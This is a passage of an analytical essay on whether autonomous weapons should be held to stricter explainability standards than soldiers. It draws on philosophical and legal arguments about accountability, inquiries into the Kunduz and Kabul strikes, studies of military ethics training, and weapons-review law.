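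But the same distinction also helps the case for machines. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, courts and finance rather than weapons, conclude that people can trust a model they cannot explain as long as it is justifiable. A commander could try to justify an opaque weapon by citing its test record, the lack of farm traffic in the area and the military value of destroying launchers. But he could not answer for the choice of this truck, because he never considered it.

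People can reasonably disagree about how much that matters. Someone who shares Sparrow's view of what relatives deserve will want a person who judged this truck and can say why, but someone who mainly wants attacks to be justified may accept a commander who had good reason to expect the weapon to attack the right targets.

### Reasons that bind the speaker

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, defends human explanations with an argument that holds even if the explanations are false when given. Peters grants that people sometimes misreport why they made a decision. But a recruiter who says "I rejected this applicant for lack of experience" also commits herself to being someone who rejects people for that reason, and her colleagues will expect her to act accordingly. If she hires an equally inexperienced applicant the next day, they will accuse her of inconsistency rather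 than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days.

As people grow up, they learn to avoid such criticism by acting in line with what they have said, a process philosophers call mindshaping. It cannot change what caused the first rejection, but it can make lack of experience one of the causes of the next one. The explanation, though false of the first rejection, then becomes a fairly reliable guide to later ones.

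Explanation software has no such effect on the system it explains. Peters imagines a program that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, a second program may report that a prediction was based on age when the first program used ethnicity. Someone who relies on the report will still often guess the next prediction correctly. But the report is false, and repeating it doesn't make it true, so the error remains until a programmer notices it.

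Peters thinks opaque systems can hardly avoid this. If the second program could force the first to follow its simple account, the simple account would be making the predictions, and people would have no reason to keep the complicated system, which they chose for its accuracy. Peters assumes, for the sake of argument, that greater accuracy always brings greater opacity, which some researchers dispute.

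In the farm truck case, the soldier fired because of a shout but told his platoon that he fired because of the tubes. The others will hold him to what he said, so the next time somebody shouts, he has a reason to look for tubes first. The weapon's heat map also highlights the pipes, but the network still responds to the sand, so the next vehicle parked on sand is in as much danger as before.

The best evidence for the claim about humans comes from follow-ups to experiments in which researchers tricked people into defending a choice they had not made. People who picked one of two photographed faces and then unwittingly gave reasons for preferring the other kept picking the face they had defended when they saw the pair again. In a study of political attitudes, researchers misled some participants about which side of a policy question they had taken. Many accepted the reversed view as their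 own, and it persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

These results show people acting in line with reasons they had made up, although the choices were about faces and policies and nobody was in danger. Peters also argues that people rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, so they must generally keep to their stated reasons. This is weaker evidence, because inconsistency is easy to miss. For example, a platoon in combat is unlikely to record which strangers it left alone even though they looked armed.

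Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's. People can fail to keep their commitments through weakness of will, and Peters knew of no study that tested whether people's explanations or software's better predict later decisions. He also compares a single person with a single opaque system, and leaves aside arrangements that combine people with software they can follow. That restriction matters for weapons because an armed force has engineers. If they discover that the network relies on sand, they can retrain it, even though this correction comes from outside the machine and may come late.

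Self-regulation also makes people consistent, but not necessarily right. Suppose a soldier in Kunar said he fired because men with a rifle were digging on the ridge, and then held himself strictly to that standard. He would fire at the next group of girls with sickles too, because his mistake was in what he thought he saw. To do better, he would have to learn why he mistook the girls for men with a rifle.

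### What a court has to prove

Courts can punish a soldier without seeing into his mind. They infer what he intended or knew largely from the circumstances, such as his orders, what he could see from where he stood and what he did next. His own account is one more piece of evidence, and a court can disbelieve it. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the court also has to judge humans, and it can infer what they intended or knew in the same way.

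Heller defends autonomous weapons by arguing that gaps in accountability count against them only if they are larger than the gaps that exist when soldiers do the fighting. Someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is as guilty as someone who uses a rifle, and the order or the programming will probably leave a trace in the system. Someone who activates the weapon knowing that a crime is virtually certain is guilty too. Customary international law sometimes also punishes recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing the risk.

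Critics reply that so many people are involved with an autonomous weapon that each can blame another. Heller thinks the number of people may make a conviction easier. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested it may have known that it could not tell the uniforms apart, even if the officer who activated it did not. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

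Heller concedes that no one would be criminally responsible for an error by an autonomous weapon that nobody foresaw, but says the same is true of soldiers' errors. A soldier who attacks an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime. Neither has one who kills a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. For Heller, the remaining question is whether machines will make such errors more often than soldiers.

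Heller's comparison counts unpunished errors but leaves out the share of errors for which someone can be convicted. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 20 targets and courts can convict someone for 2 of the attacks, while autonomous weapons doing the same job wrongly attack 10 targets and courts can convict nobody. The comparison favours the weapons, by 10 unpunished errors to 18, even though the share of errors that can lead to a conviction falls from a tenth to zero. A person who values answerability because it might prevent mistakes should probably accept this trade, but Sparrow has no reason to, because he thinks someone must be able to answer for the dead.

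Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, also rejects Heller's baseline. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) accepts that soldiers' mistakes mostly go unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. The law mainly addresses intended harm, governments often lack the will to pursue other cases, and calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. The officer who estimates casualties can blame the commander for pressing for a low figure, while the commander blames the intelligence. AI adds more people to this chain, including those who label the training data. If the existing record is bad, showing that autonomous weapons would do no worse is a poor defence of them.

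### What a commander should have known

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Negligence is therefore enough to convict him, which is not true of most war crimes. Nearly all scholars agree that a machine cannot be the subordinate under this rule, since it cannot commit a crime. The subordinates are the people who program and operate the weapon, and their commander can be responsible for crimes they commit.

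According to Heller, this leaves very little out. In the case of Naser Orić, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not name the culprits, only show that they belonged to a unit or group under the commander's control. If nobody involved had a guilty mind, there is no crime for the commander to answer for, but the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake. Once a weapon has gone wrong in a particular way, the commander will find it much harder to plead ignorance if it happens again.

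However, "should have known" assumes there was something a careful commander could have found out. A platoon commander usually can find out, by talking to the soldiers, hearing complaints about them, and drawing on his own experience of how tired and frightened people behave. A careful commander using the weapon whose network learned to associate launchers with sand would ask for the test results, and they would be excellent, because most of the launchers in the test photographs also stood on sand. If the weapon then destroys a truck on a sandy road, he did not know that this would happen, and it is hard to maintain that he should have. After that he is on notice that the weapon sometimes attacks trucks, but unless somebody finds out about the sand, he cannot tell which missions to refuse, so he can only ground the weapon altogether or go on accepting the risk.

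Bo expects criminal guilt to depend on whether the risks were foreseeable and understandable, and warns that with some kinds of AI a court may be unable to establish causation. The human error may also happen long before the harm. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank of Emory University calls this "temporal accountability collapse", because the classification errors arise during training, years before the strike. Courts might also blame the wrong person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which control had shifted to automated systems but responsibility stayed with the pilot. As of May 2025 no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI targeting system, so it is not known how courts will rule.

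An explainability requirement could make the commander answerable, even though the weapon never will be, because the commander would know in advance where the weapon goes wrong. The officer in Heller's example needed to know about the police uniforms before activating the weapon, though he might have learned as much from thorough testing against many kinds of uniform as from an explanation.

### The hospital in Kunduz

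All this assumes that armed forces make soldiers answer for their mistakes, and two American inquiries give some idea of how far they do. The first concerned the attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015. Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence, according to CENTCOM (2016), the American military command for the region.

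The investigators established a good deal about how the decision went wrong. The intended target was about 400 metres from the hospital. The hospital's correct coordinates were on the American no-strike list, but the gunship's crew did not have ready access to it. It was night, and the crew could see no emblem marking the building as a hospital. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew opened fire at about 2.08 a.m. and the hospital's staff began alerting American officials at about 2.19. The message took until about 2.38 to reach someone who realised what was happening and stopped the attack.

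The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders puts the number at 42, including 14 of its staff. None of the Americans knew they were firing on a hospital, and the inquiry blamed a combination of human error, fatigue and faulty equipment. This explanation was specific enough to act on, although it isn't a full causal account of anyone's thinking and doesn't explain why the man directing the crew gave the circular answer that Kovite quotes.

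Sixteen service members, including a general, were considered for discipline. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. A reprimand can stall an officer's career, but Eckel (2016), in *USA*, reports that nobody faced a court martial. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a label that CENTCOM says is typically reserved for intentional acts. A Human Rights Watch researcher quoted in The Intercept (2016) objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The published report left out the names of those involved, so by Sparrow's standard the relatives received some of the reasons but did not learn who was responsible.

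### The car in Kabul

The second inquiry, into an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, led to no punishment. American forces were leaving Afghanistan, and three days earlier a bomb at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The drone's operators fired on a car that they believed was carrying explosives for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, posed no threat. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The youngest was two, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns for the protection of civilians in war.

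The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved in the strike. According to a fact sheet on his findings, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), those involved sincerely believed that the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of intelligence and eight hours of watching it move around the city. Said attributed the result to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, by Kaufman and Liebermann, reports that he also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. The fact sheet gives as a mitigating factor that those carrying out the strike had less time than investigators to study the information.

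Here an outsider identified an influence that the people under it probably could not have reported. An operator could list the car's suspicious stops, but he would have had trouble noticing that they seemed suspicious because he already suspected the car. If an inquiry can uncover influences like this, the case for tolerating this kind of opacity in soldiers is better than Kovite's examples suggest. But Said inferred the bias from what people did, much as a court infers intent, and people without access to the classified full report cannot check his inference.

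Said found no violation of the law and called the strike "an honest mistake", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He recommended no criminal discipline, as The Intercept (2021) reports, and left accountability to the chain of command. That December the Pentagon announced it would discipline no one. Said also advised several times against drawing wider conclusions from a strike carried out under such pressure, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

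By the higher count, the two strikes killed 52 people, and no one stood trial for either, as one would expect from Heller's account of honest mistakes. This is a problem for the view that criminal punishment separates soldiers from machines. The inquiries into the strikes better support the reply that a soldier can be made to answer. But investigators could also question commanders, engineers and weapons reviewers under oath after an autonomous weapon's mistake, although they would have no witness who had looked at the target and judged it.

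Secrecy also weakens the process Peters describes. Others hold a person to his stated reasons by remembering them and objecting when he departs from them. After Kabul, only people inside the armed forces could do that, and the public did not have the operators' names or detailed reasons.

### Taking responsibility, and what follows from it

Soldiers sometimes answer for a decision without being made to. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos remembers immediately telling his commander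 that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

Ramos took responsibility before anyone could have established what had gone wrong, which was possible because taking responsibility is different from explaining. He explains that every input pointed the same way, but not why they were all wrong. He argues from this experience that people should keep making the decision to kill in close ground combat, although he thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped him that day.

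Ramos's position was fairly similar to that of a commander with an autonomous weapon. He relied on others to identify the target, and he could not inspect their perception. An officer whose autonomous weapon had destroyed the farm truck could make the same admission. But Ramos had approved that particular attack, and he could have asked the snipers exactly what they had seen.

Neither his account nor the inquiries can show whether having to answer for a mistake makes people less likely to repeat it. After Kunduz, commanders disciplined those involved, gave more than 9,000 people extra training, revised the targeting rules and had the no-strike list loaded onto aircraft before take-off. If mistakes became rarer afterwards, nobody could tell which of these measures had made the difference.

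A simulator could separate the effect of having to explain a mistake from the effect of being told about it. Researchers could show soldiers filmed scenes of people carrying rifles or farm tools, ask them when they would fire, and tell everyone which judgments were wrong. Half the soldiers would also have to explain each mistake to an officer who could challenge the explanation and whose assessment affected their careers. Some weeks later, everyone would judge new scenes. If Peters is right, the soldiers who had explained themselves would keep more closely to the reasons they had given. But they might become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and answerability would protect people only if it reduced mistakes. The researchers would need to count missed threats as well as civilians shot, since soldiers who dread the questioning might stop firing.

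Testing the double-standard argument also requires a comparison with a network that engineers have retrained after studying its mistakes on the same scenes. If that network improved as much as the soldiers who had to answer for their decisions, being made to answer would no longer be a reason to expect soldiers to learn better than machines.

Field evidence would be harder to get. Armed forces could compare units that follow up their mistakes differently, but only if soldiers report those mistakes, and the prospect of a reprimand gives them a reason not to. The no-strike list is simpler, because a crew with the list on board can check a hospital's coordinates whether or not anyone was punished for the last mistake. Engineers could load the same list into an autonomous weapon.

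## The reply that soldiers are trained and supervised

Critics of the double-standard argument can also reply that commanders have never relied on soldiers' insight into their own minds. Commanders rely on institutional control, which is the selection, training, rules, supervision and inquiry by which an armed force shapes and checks its members' conduct. A no-strike list, for example, can keep a gunship away from a hospital even if nobody understands how its crew think. On this view, a machine without comparable controls might have to be more transparent than a soldier to be equally safe.

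People accept opaque advice on similar grounds in civilian life. Clients often follow a solicitor's recommendation without hearing everything that went into it. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* argues that the advice can still be justified, because solicitors work within a framework of professional competence and accountability. But the solicitor in that example must also be ready to explain the advice on request, so the framework doesn't fully replace explanation.

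### From recruitment to review

Control over soldiers starts with recruitment. Recruiters turn away people whose eyesight, health, test results or criminal records make them unsuitable, and commanders later decide who becomes a sniper or joins a drone crew. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that officers should know their subordinates well enough to adjust how much each may decide. For example, an officer who notices that a soldier is in distress should give him explicit orders about what he may and may not do. The officer can do this without the soldier explaining how he thinks.

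Recruits then practise telling targets from everything else. An instructor might show them pictures of rocket launchers from the side or half hidden by trees, mixed in with pictures of trucks carrying pipes or timber, and correct every wrong answer. The recruits don't have to say what distinguishes a launcher as long as they identify the pictures correctly. Up to this point their training is much like the network's.

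Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom soldiers may use force, leave some decisions to their commanders. A rule might forbid firing on any vehicle near a village without the company commander's approval. A soldier who thinks he sees a launcher there has to report it, and the commander, who is probably less frightened and has other information, decides whether to fire.

The sergeants and officers who supervise soldiers have had the same training and know which mistakes soldiers still tend to make after it. They can ask a soldier what he sees, tell him to wait, or overrule him. But in Kunar, a commander missed the mistake and approved the attack on the girls. Supervision adds little when the supervisor is looking at the same scene as the soldiers or relies on their description of it.

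After an engagement, the unit and sometimes outside investigators review what happened, and instructors can change the training, for instance by adding pictures of girls cutting grass to the drill. This can happen without punishment, which is rare after honest mistakes, but someone has to discover the mistake first. In Kunar, that happened only because the district police reported it.

### Predicting a mind nobody can see into

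A platoon leader cannot observe how much weight a soldier gives to a long object on someone's back. She can still predict fairly well what he will do, because she has watched him and dozens of others in training and has done the same exercises herself. Her prediction assumes that he will act much like other people with his training and that today's situation resembles the ones they trained for.

A supervisor can understand a soldier's decisions partly because she is human too. If haze makes the ridge hard for her to see, it is hard for him to see too, and she knows what a week of attacks does to people because it has done the same to her. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about medicine, where knowing the social norms behind human decisions makes them easier to understand than an AI system's, even when the people who made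 them cannot explain them. An outsider's explanation, based on the circumstances of a decision, may be as good as the decision-maker's own.

Some of this understanding may be illusory, as experiments by Bonezzi's team suggest. Shared training can also give soldiers and their leaders the same blind spot. If a company has learned to recognise Afghan women by their headscarves, the platoon leader will mistake bareheaded girls for men just as her soldiers do.

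The first assumption is safer for autonomous weapons than for soldiers. Copies that run the same network with the same weights will give the same score to the same image, so testing one copy is enough, although they also share their errors. The second assumption is much less safe. The platoon leader sees a truck on sand and a truck on tarmac as the same problem, but a network that learned to associate launchers with sand may score them very differently. She can't tell from her own experience of looking at trucks which situations are unlike the network's training. This seems to be the best reason to think that institutional control suits soldiers better than machines, and it is a problem that an explanation would be useful for.

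### Institutions and individual minds

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure turned the institutional reply into a general argument in 2021. Da Silva (2023) sets out this argument in order to reject it in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Maclure starts from public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that, roughly, those who exercise power over others must be able to give reasons that are open to scrutiny and compatible with a conception of justice that citizens can share. Maclure concludes that the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

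Maclure argues that the opacity of human minds doesn't excuse opaque machines, because comparing one brain with one network leaves out the institutions in which people reason. We may be unable to inspect a judge's brain, but a court hears both sides and an appeal court can review the ruling. These procedures supply reasons that an individual's own account lacks. According to Maclure, nothing comparable makes up for the opacity of a network, since researchers cannot translate its code into justifications in ordinary language.

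The argument fits courts better than targeting. The driver of the farm truck gets no hearing before a soldier fires, the decision may take seconds, and an inquiry's full report may be classified. Maclure's institutions are mostly reduced to training beforehand and investigation afterwards. Public reason also concerns what governments owe the people they govern, so showing that an army owes the same to foreign civilians requires a further argument, perhaps Sparrow's.

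Institutions can also make individual judgment worse. After a Pentagon survey revealed problems with the treatment of civilians in Iraq, Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, said soldiers were confused about the rules on interrogation and prisoners. It blamed senior civilian leaders for this confusion because they had urged commanders to "take the gloves off". Maclure's reply therefore needs evidence that military institutions improve soldiers' conduct.

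### Whether training changes conduct

The survey was the first in a series of Army mental-health studies in Iraq to ask about ethics. Between August and October 2006, a team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a non-combatant, according to the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Soldiers who were very angry or had seen a great deal of combat were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

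*Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on moral injury, reports that more than 28 per cent of the soldiers and 31 per cent of the Marines had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond, though they had already had ethics training. It describes traditional military ethics training as ineffective, partly because it consists of lectures on rules. Supervision also had a gap, because fewer than half of the troops would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official credits leadership and training with keeping angry troops from mistreating anyone, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who said they had mistreated someone.

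The U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) reports another anonymous survey, of 2,279 soldiers, in 2007. The rates of misconduct had barely changed, and the Army still had no systematic programme of battlefield-ethics training. The general commanding one of the divisions in Iraq then ordered such a programme. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes the results in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

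Senior leaders taught the officers and sergeants directly under them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training reached everyone. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Small groups watched clips from war films, including a scene from *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers have to decide whether a child is a fighter. Their leader then took them through scripted questions. The researchers compared 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the 2007 survey with 421 who answered the same questions three to four months after the training. They chose both groups at random, and most soldiers were in only one of them.

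| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | No |
| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
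| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |

The fall in property damage is large for such a short course. But the study had no comparison brigade that went without the training, and every figure comes from what soldiers reported about themselves or their units. Their leaders had just told them which answers were right, so the training might have changed what they admitted as well as what they did.

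The fighting may also have eased, which would matter because combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct. About half of each group had been attacked or ambushed during the deployment, although the later group had been in Iraq roughly seven months longer. That would fit a quieter second half of the tour. But some experiences, such as seeing dead Americans, were more common in the later group. Warner and colleagues also point out that in the 2007 survey as a whole, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct, so time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The training likely did some good, but the study can't show how much.

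The choice of questions matters more for the argument about targeting. Soldiers who smash furniture or kick a prisoner generally know what they are doing. The soldiers in Kunar thought they were firing at armed men, so they could have truthfully denied every kind of misconduct in the survey. The questions closest to targeting were about the rules of engagement, and the changes in those answers were small enough to be due to chance. The training may have made soldiers more restrained, but the study gives no reason to think that it improved their ability to recognise a target.

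It is also unclear how well soldiers apply classroom lessons in combat. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* argues that stress makes people think automatically, and recommends practising under realistic conditions, for instance by having soldiers name their feelings and take another person's perspective. *Battlefield ethics training* likewise favours including ethical dilemmas in intense field exercises. Both proposals are plausible, but the first paper leaves it to later studies to test whether its methods change behaviour.

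### Institutions around machines

Even if institutional control works well on soldiers, an armed force may be able to apply it to machines too. Da Silva makes this argument against Maclure about medical AI. A hospital AI tool typically has to meet a performance standard at each stage of clinical trials, and many tools must also pass a safety review before sale. Health services may then study whether the tool is worth buying, and professional guidelines set out when doctors should use it. At every step someone has to justify using the tool, and they can do so by citing its results without describing its inner workings.

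Da Silva thinks Maclure's demand is ambiguous. It could mean that people are owed an account of how the system reached its decision. That demand faces the usual problems, including that explanation software can mislead its users and that the most accurate systems are often opaque. Or it could mean that people are owed reasons for allowing the system to be used at all, which institutions can give even when the system is opaque.

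Da Silva imagines a medical tool that has long performed well on varied groups of patients and in varied settings, under regular audit. Explanation software then produces a bizarre account of which inputs mattered. He would investigate but leave the tool on the market. In the equivalent weapon case, the weapon hits only launchers in test after test, but the heat map highlights the sand. Here the bizarre account is a warning that the tests have missed something. Tests in varied settings would also have revealed the problem, but only if the testers had thought to put launchers on tarmac and farm trucks on sand.

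This is a known weakness of machine learning. *Putting explainable AI in context*, a paper on medical AI, observes that many such systems detect correlations without distinguishing the spurious ones. Da Silva wants stricter evidence for tools that keep learning, along with outside audits after release, and defends opaque AI only for "at least lower risk" uses, which plainly exclude autonomous weapons.

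The medical model may also not carry over for other reasons. Hospitals usually find out whether a patient recovered, but an army that strikes a truck from the air may never learn who was in it. Unlike a disease, an enemy can also study how a weapon behaves and disguise a school bus or a launcher accordingly. A weapon could therefore pass a fair trial and perform much worse a month later.

Heller proposes institutional control designed for weapons. He calls it "meaningful human certification", a term the engineer M. L. Cummings introduced in 2019. Before the attack, people select a lawful target or class of targets, then make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Heller prefers this to "meaningful human control", which on a common definition requires a person to follow events in the target area, have time to deliberate and be able to call off the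 attack.

His objection is that people are bad at supervising machines in combat. They trust a reliable system too much, even when warned about its errors, and may trust it too little after seeing it fail. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* ignored information from their own combat system that an Iranian airliner was climbing, and shot it down. Fast weapons and swarms will make supervision harder. The people who program and activate a weapon can think through their decisions beforehand, when they are rested and not under fire.

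Certification has an advantage that training soldiers lacks, which is that testers can examine a network for as long as they like. If a weapon wrongly attacks in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent test scenes without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a weapon has probability p of making a wrong attack in each test scene, and the scenes are independent, its chance of getting through n scenes without an error falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that the weapon makes fewer than one wrong attack in a thousand decisions, testers therefore need about 3,000 scenes without an error. A computer can run that many in an afternoon, but a soldier would be exhausted or bored long before the end.

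But the calculation holds only if the test scenes are a fair sample of those the weapon will encounter in use. The people who photographed launchers on sand were presumably calm and well rested, so Heller's cooler conditions would not have helped them. His standard also requires a reliable figure for how often soldiers make mistakes on the same mission, and an army doesn't have one if it learns about some of its mistakes from the local police.

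### Orders that a machine cannot understand

Officers exercise much of their control over soldiers by talking to them. Most Western armies officially follow a doctrine called mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the operation's purpose and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues explain in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that this depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and what the doctrine calls disciplined initiative, meaning that subordinates act independently within the commander's intent.

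Hepworth and colleagues' table, which draws on earlier work, rates how far each principle applies to machines. Competence and the acceptance of risk apply. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply in part, depending on the task. Mutual trust does not apply, because a commander can become confident in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. Hepworth and colleagues nonetheless want armed forces to treat machines as subordinates who act within a commander's intent, because constant human control would lose the benefits of autonomy.

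The difference is easiest to see when something changes. Suppose the platoon leader hears that farmers will be moving irrigation pipes along the road all week. She tells her soldiers, who know that the operation is meant to stop rockets from hitting a town. They will look harder at trucks carrying tubes, and they will probably apply the same caution to a truck carrying telegraph poles, which nobody mentioned. One of them may reply that pipes and launch tubes look the same from where he is, and ask to move closer. If she is using a weapon with an ordinary recognition network, she can restrict its area, switch it off or ask engineers to retrain the network on photographs of pipes. The retraining may not help the network with telegraph poles, and the weapon won't report that its view is too poor to tell pipes from launch tubes.

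This limit is less fixed than it used to be. Engineers could add a language model that accepts the warning in ordinary words and gives sensible answers about what the weapon would do with telegraph poles. The platoon leader would then need evidence that those answers matched what the weapon would fire at. She has a similar problem with soldiers, but she has known people all her life and has some idea of when they mean what they say.

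Soldiers who understand an order can also reinterpret it. Warner and colleagues report that in the 2006 survey, 11 per cent of soldiers said members of their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6 per cent said members ignored them. A separate program that blocks firing within a kilometre of a village will work the same way on the last day of a tour as on the first, but it will also block a shot that would have saved the village. Armed forces that use such a program gain obedience but lose flexibility, and which matters more depends on how well they can foresee the situation.

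### Trained intuition about opaque machines

If the machine cannot exercise judgment, the person who deploys it has to exercise more. Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good character, practised intuition and at least a minimal knowledge of what the system does. They draw on virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle in which a good person sees what a situation calls for without working it out from rules. A soldier with a lawful target in his sights may hesitate because the man is bathing. Nobody told him to look out for bathing, and no designer could list every such detail that might matter.

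A commander can apply the same judgment to the machine. People who work with a system for a long time get to know it, somewhat as a handler knows a dog, and learn to notice when it is reaching its limits. Wood and Rebera still think the default should be not to deploy an opaque system, and that a commander who doesn't understand what mistakes it might make should not use it.

The exception comes from their idea that a person's judgment is limited and can be used up. They describe a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If no person or more predictable system can take over some of her work, she might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and drones so that she can save her attention for other decisions. They suggest that someone who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgment left, since having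 much left would mean that she had delegated too early.

All this relies on human judgment, which is itself opaque. Wood and Rebera insist that nobody can fully put good judgment into rules, so a commander who senses that the weapon will be reliable today may be no more able to explain why to an investigator than the SEAL who credited his intuition. The difficulty of codifying judgment also doesn't show that only people can have it. Wood and Rebera argue that machines lack it, since engineers probably would have built it in if people could codify it. But networks learned to recognise launchers from examples, without anyone codifying what a launcher looks like.

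In practice, a commander has to assess how much of her own judgment remains, and exhaustion may impair that assessment too. Users also have to see a machine fail to develop intuition about it, and a good weapon rarely fails. When the network responds to sand, it may behave as usual until it destroys the truck, giving even an experienced user no warning.

Commanders' judgment can be reliable even if its workings are opaque, and an armed force could test this by recording commanders' predictions about a weapon and comparing them with what it does. Wood and Rebera don't propose such a test, but they present judgment as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards, and say that a large conflict between a commander's intuition and the rules should make her think again. Their position is reasonable with those safeguards in place, but it gives little support to the double-standard argument,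 because a commander who must know what mistakes a weapon might make needs either an explanation or very good test results.

### Testing control over machines

An experiment could show whether institutional control can replace explanation. Engineers would train, say, forty target-recognition networks and plant a hidden flaw in half of them, such as relying on sand in the image or failing to distinguish police uniforms from military ones. Teams of weapons reviewers would examine the networks using their normal procedures, without knowing which were flawed. Some teams would also get explanation software and the training photographs. If the teams without these aids found nearly all the flaws, an explainability requirement would add little to good testing. If only the teams with the aids found them, reviewers would have a strong reason to insist on the requirement.

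A different test would measure what shared training contributes. Officers would spend a month with a platoon and a month with a weapon, then predict what each would do in new scenes, including some unlike anything in the drill. If they predicted the weapon as well as the soldiers, the advantage of a human subordinate would be much smaller than the institutional reply implies. The researchers could then correct one of the weapon's mistakes and see whether the correction carried over to similar cases, as the warning about pipes should carry over to telegraph poles.

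Soldiers would have to take the same tests. Researchers could use filmed scenes to find out which members of a platoon tend to mistake tools for weapons, and then ask their sergeants to identify those soldiers. Nobody yet knows how many the sergeants would get right.

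## The view that a weapon should not be compared with a soldier

Giving soldiers and weapons the same test assumes that it makes sense to compare them. Some lawyers and philosophers deny this, because a soldier is a person with duties under the law of war, while an autonomous weapon is a thing that people use, however sophisticated its targeting. An army isn't applying a double standard if it examines how its fuses work but not how its gunners' brains work. If autonomous weapons are tools in the same sense as fuses, the opacity of soldiers is irrelevant to whether they should be explainable, and the better comparisons are with missiles, mines or perhaps working dogs.

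### Legal review of new weapons

The law already treats soldiers and weapons differently. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state in the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A weapon fails if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. States have no such duty when they enlist a recruit. Duck of Minerva's blog post *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* argues that the case for precaution therefore depends a good deal on whether people think of these machines as soldiers or as weapons.

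States must also repeat the review when they change how a weapon functions. The ICRC applies this to machine learning that alters how a weapon selects targets. If engineers retrained the network that mistook a farm truck's irrigation pipes for launch tubes, the weapon would need a new review, whereas a soldier who learned from the same mistake would return to duty without one.

Article 36 does not mention explanation. The ICRC infers that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon, because otherwise they cannot anticipate how it will operate. This inference is more convincing for prediction than for explanation. The ICRC's paper also quotes a 2021 draft from the Geneva talks that called for a full understanding of a weapon's "capabilities and limitations" and enough confidence about its effects. A reviewer could learn about a limitation from tests, such as a tendency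 to make mistakes on sandy roads, without knowing what in the network causes it.

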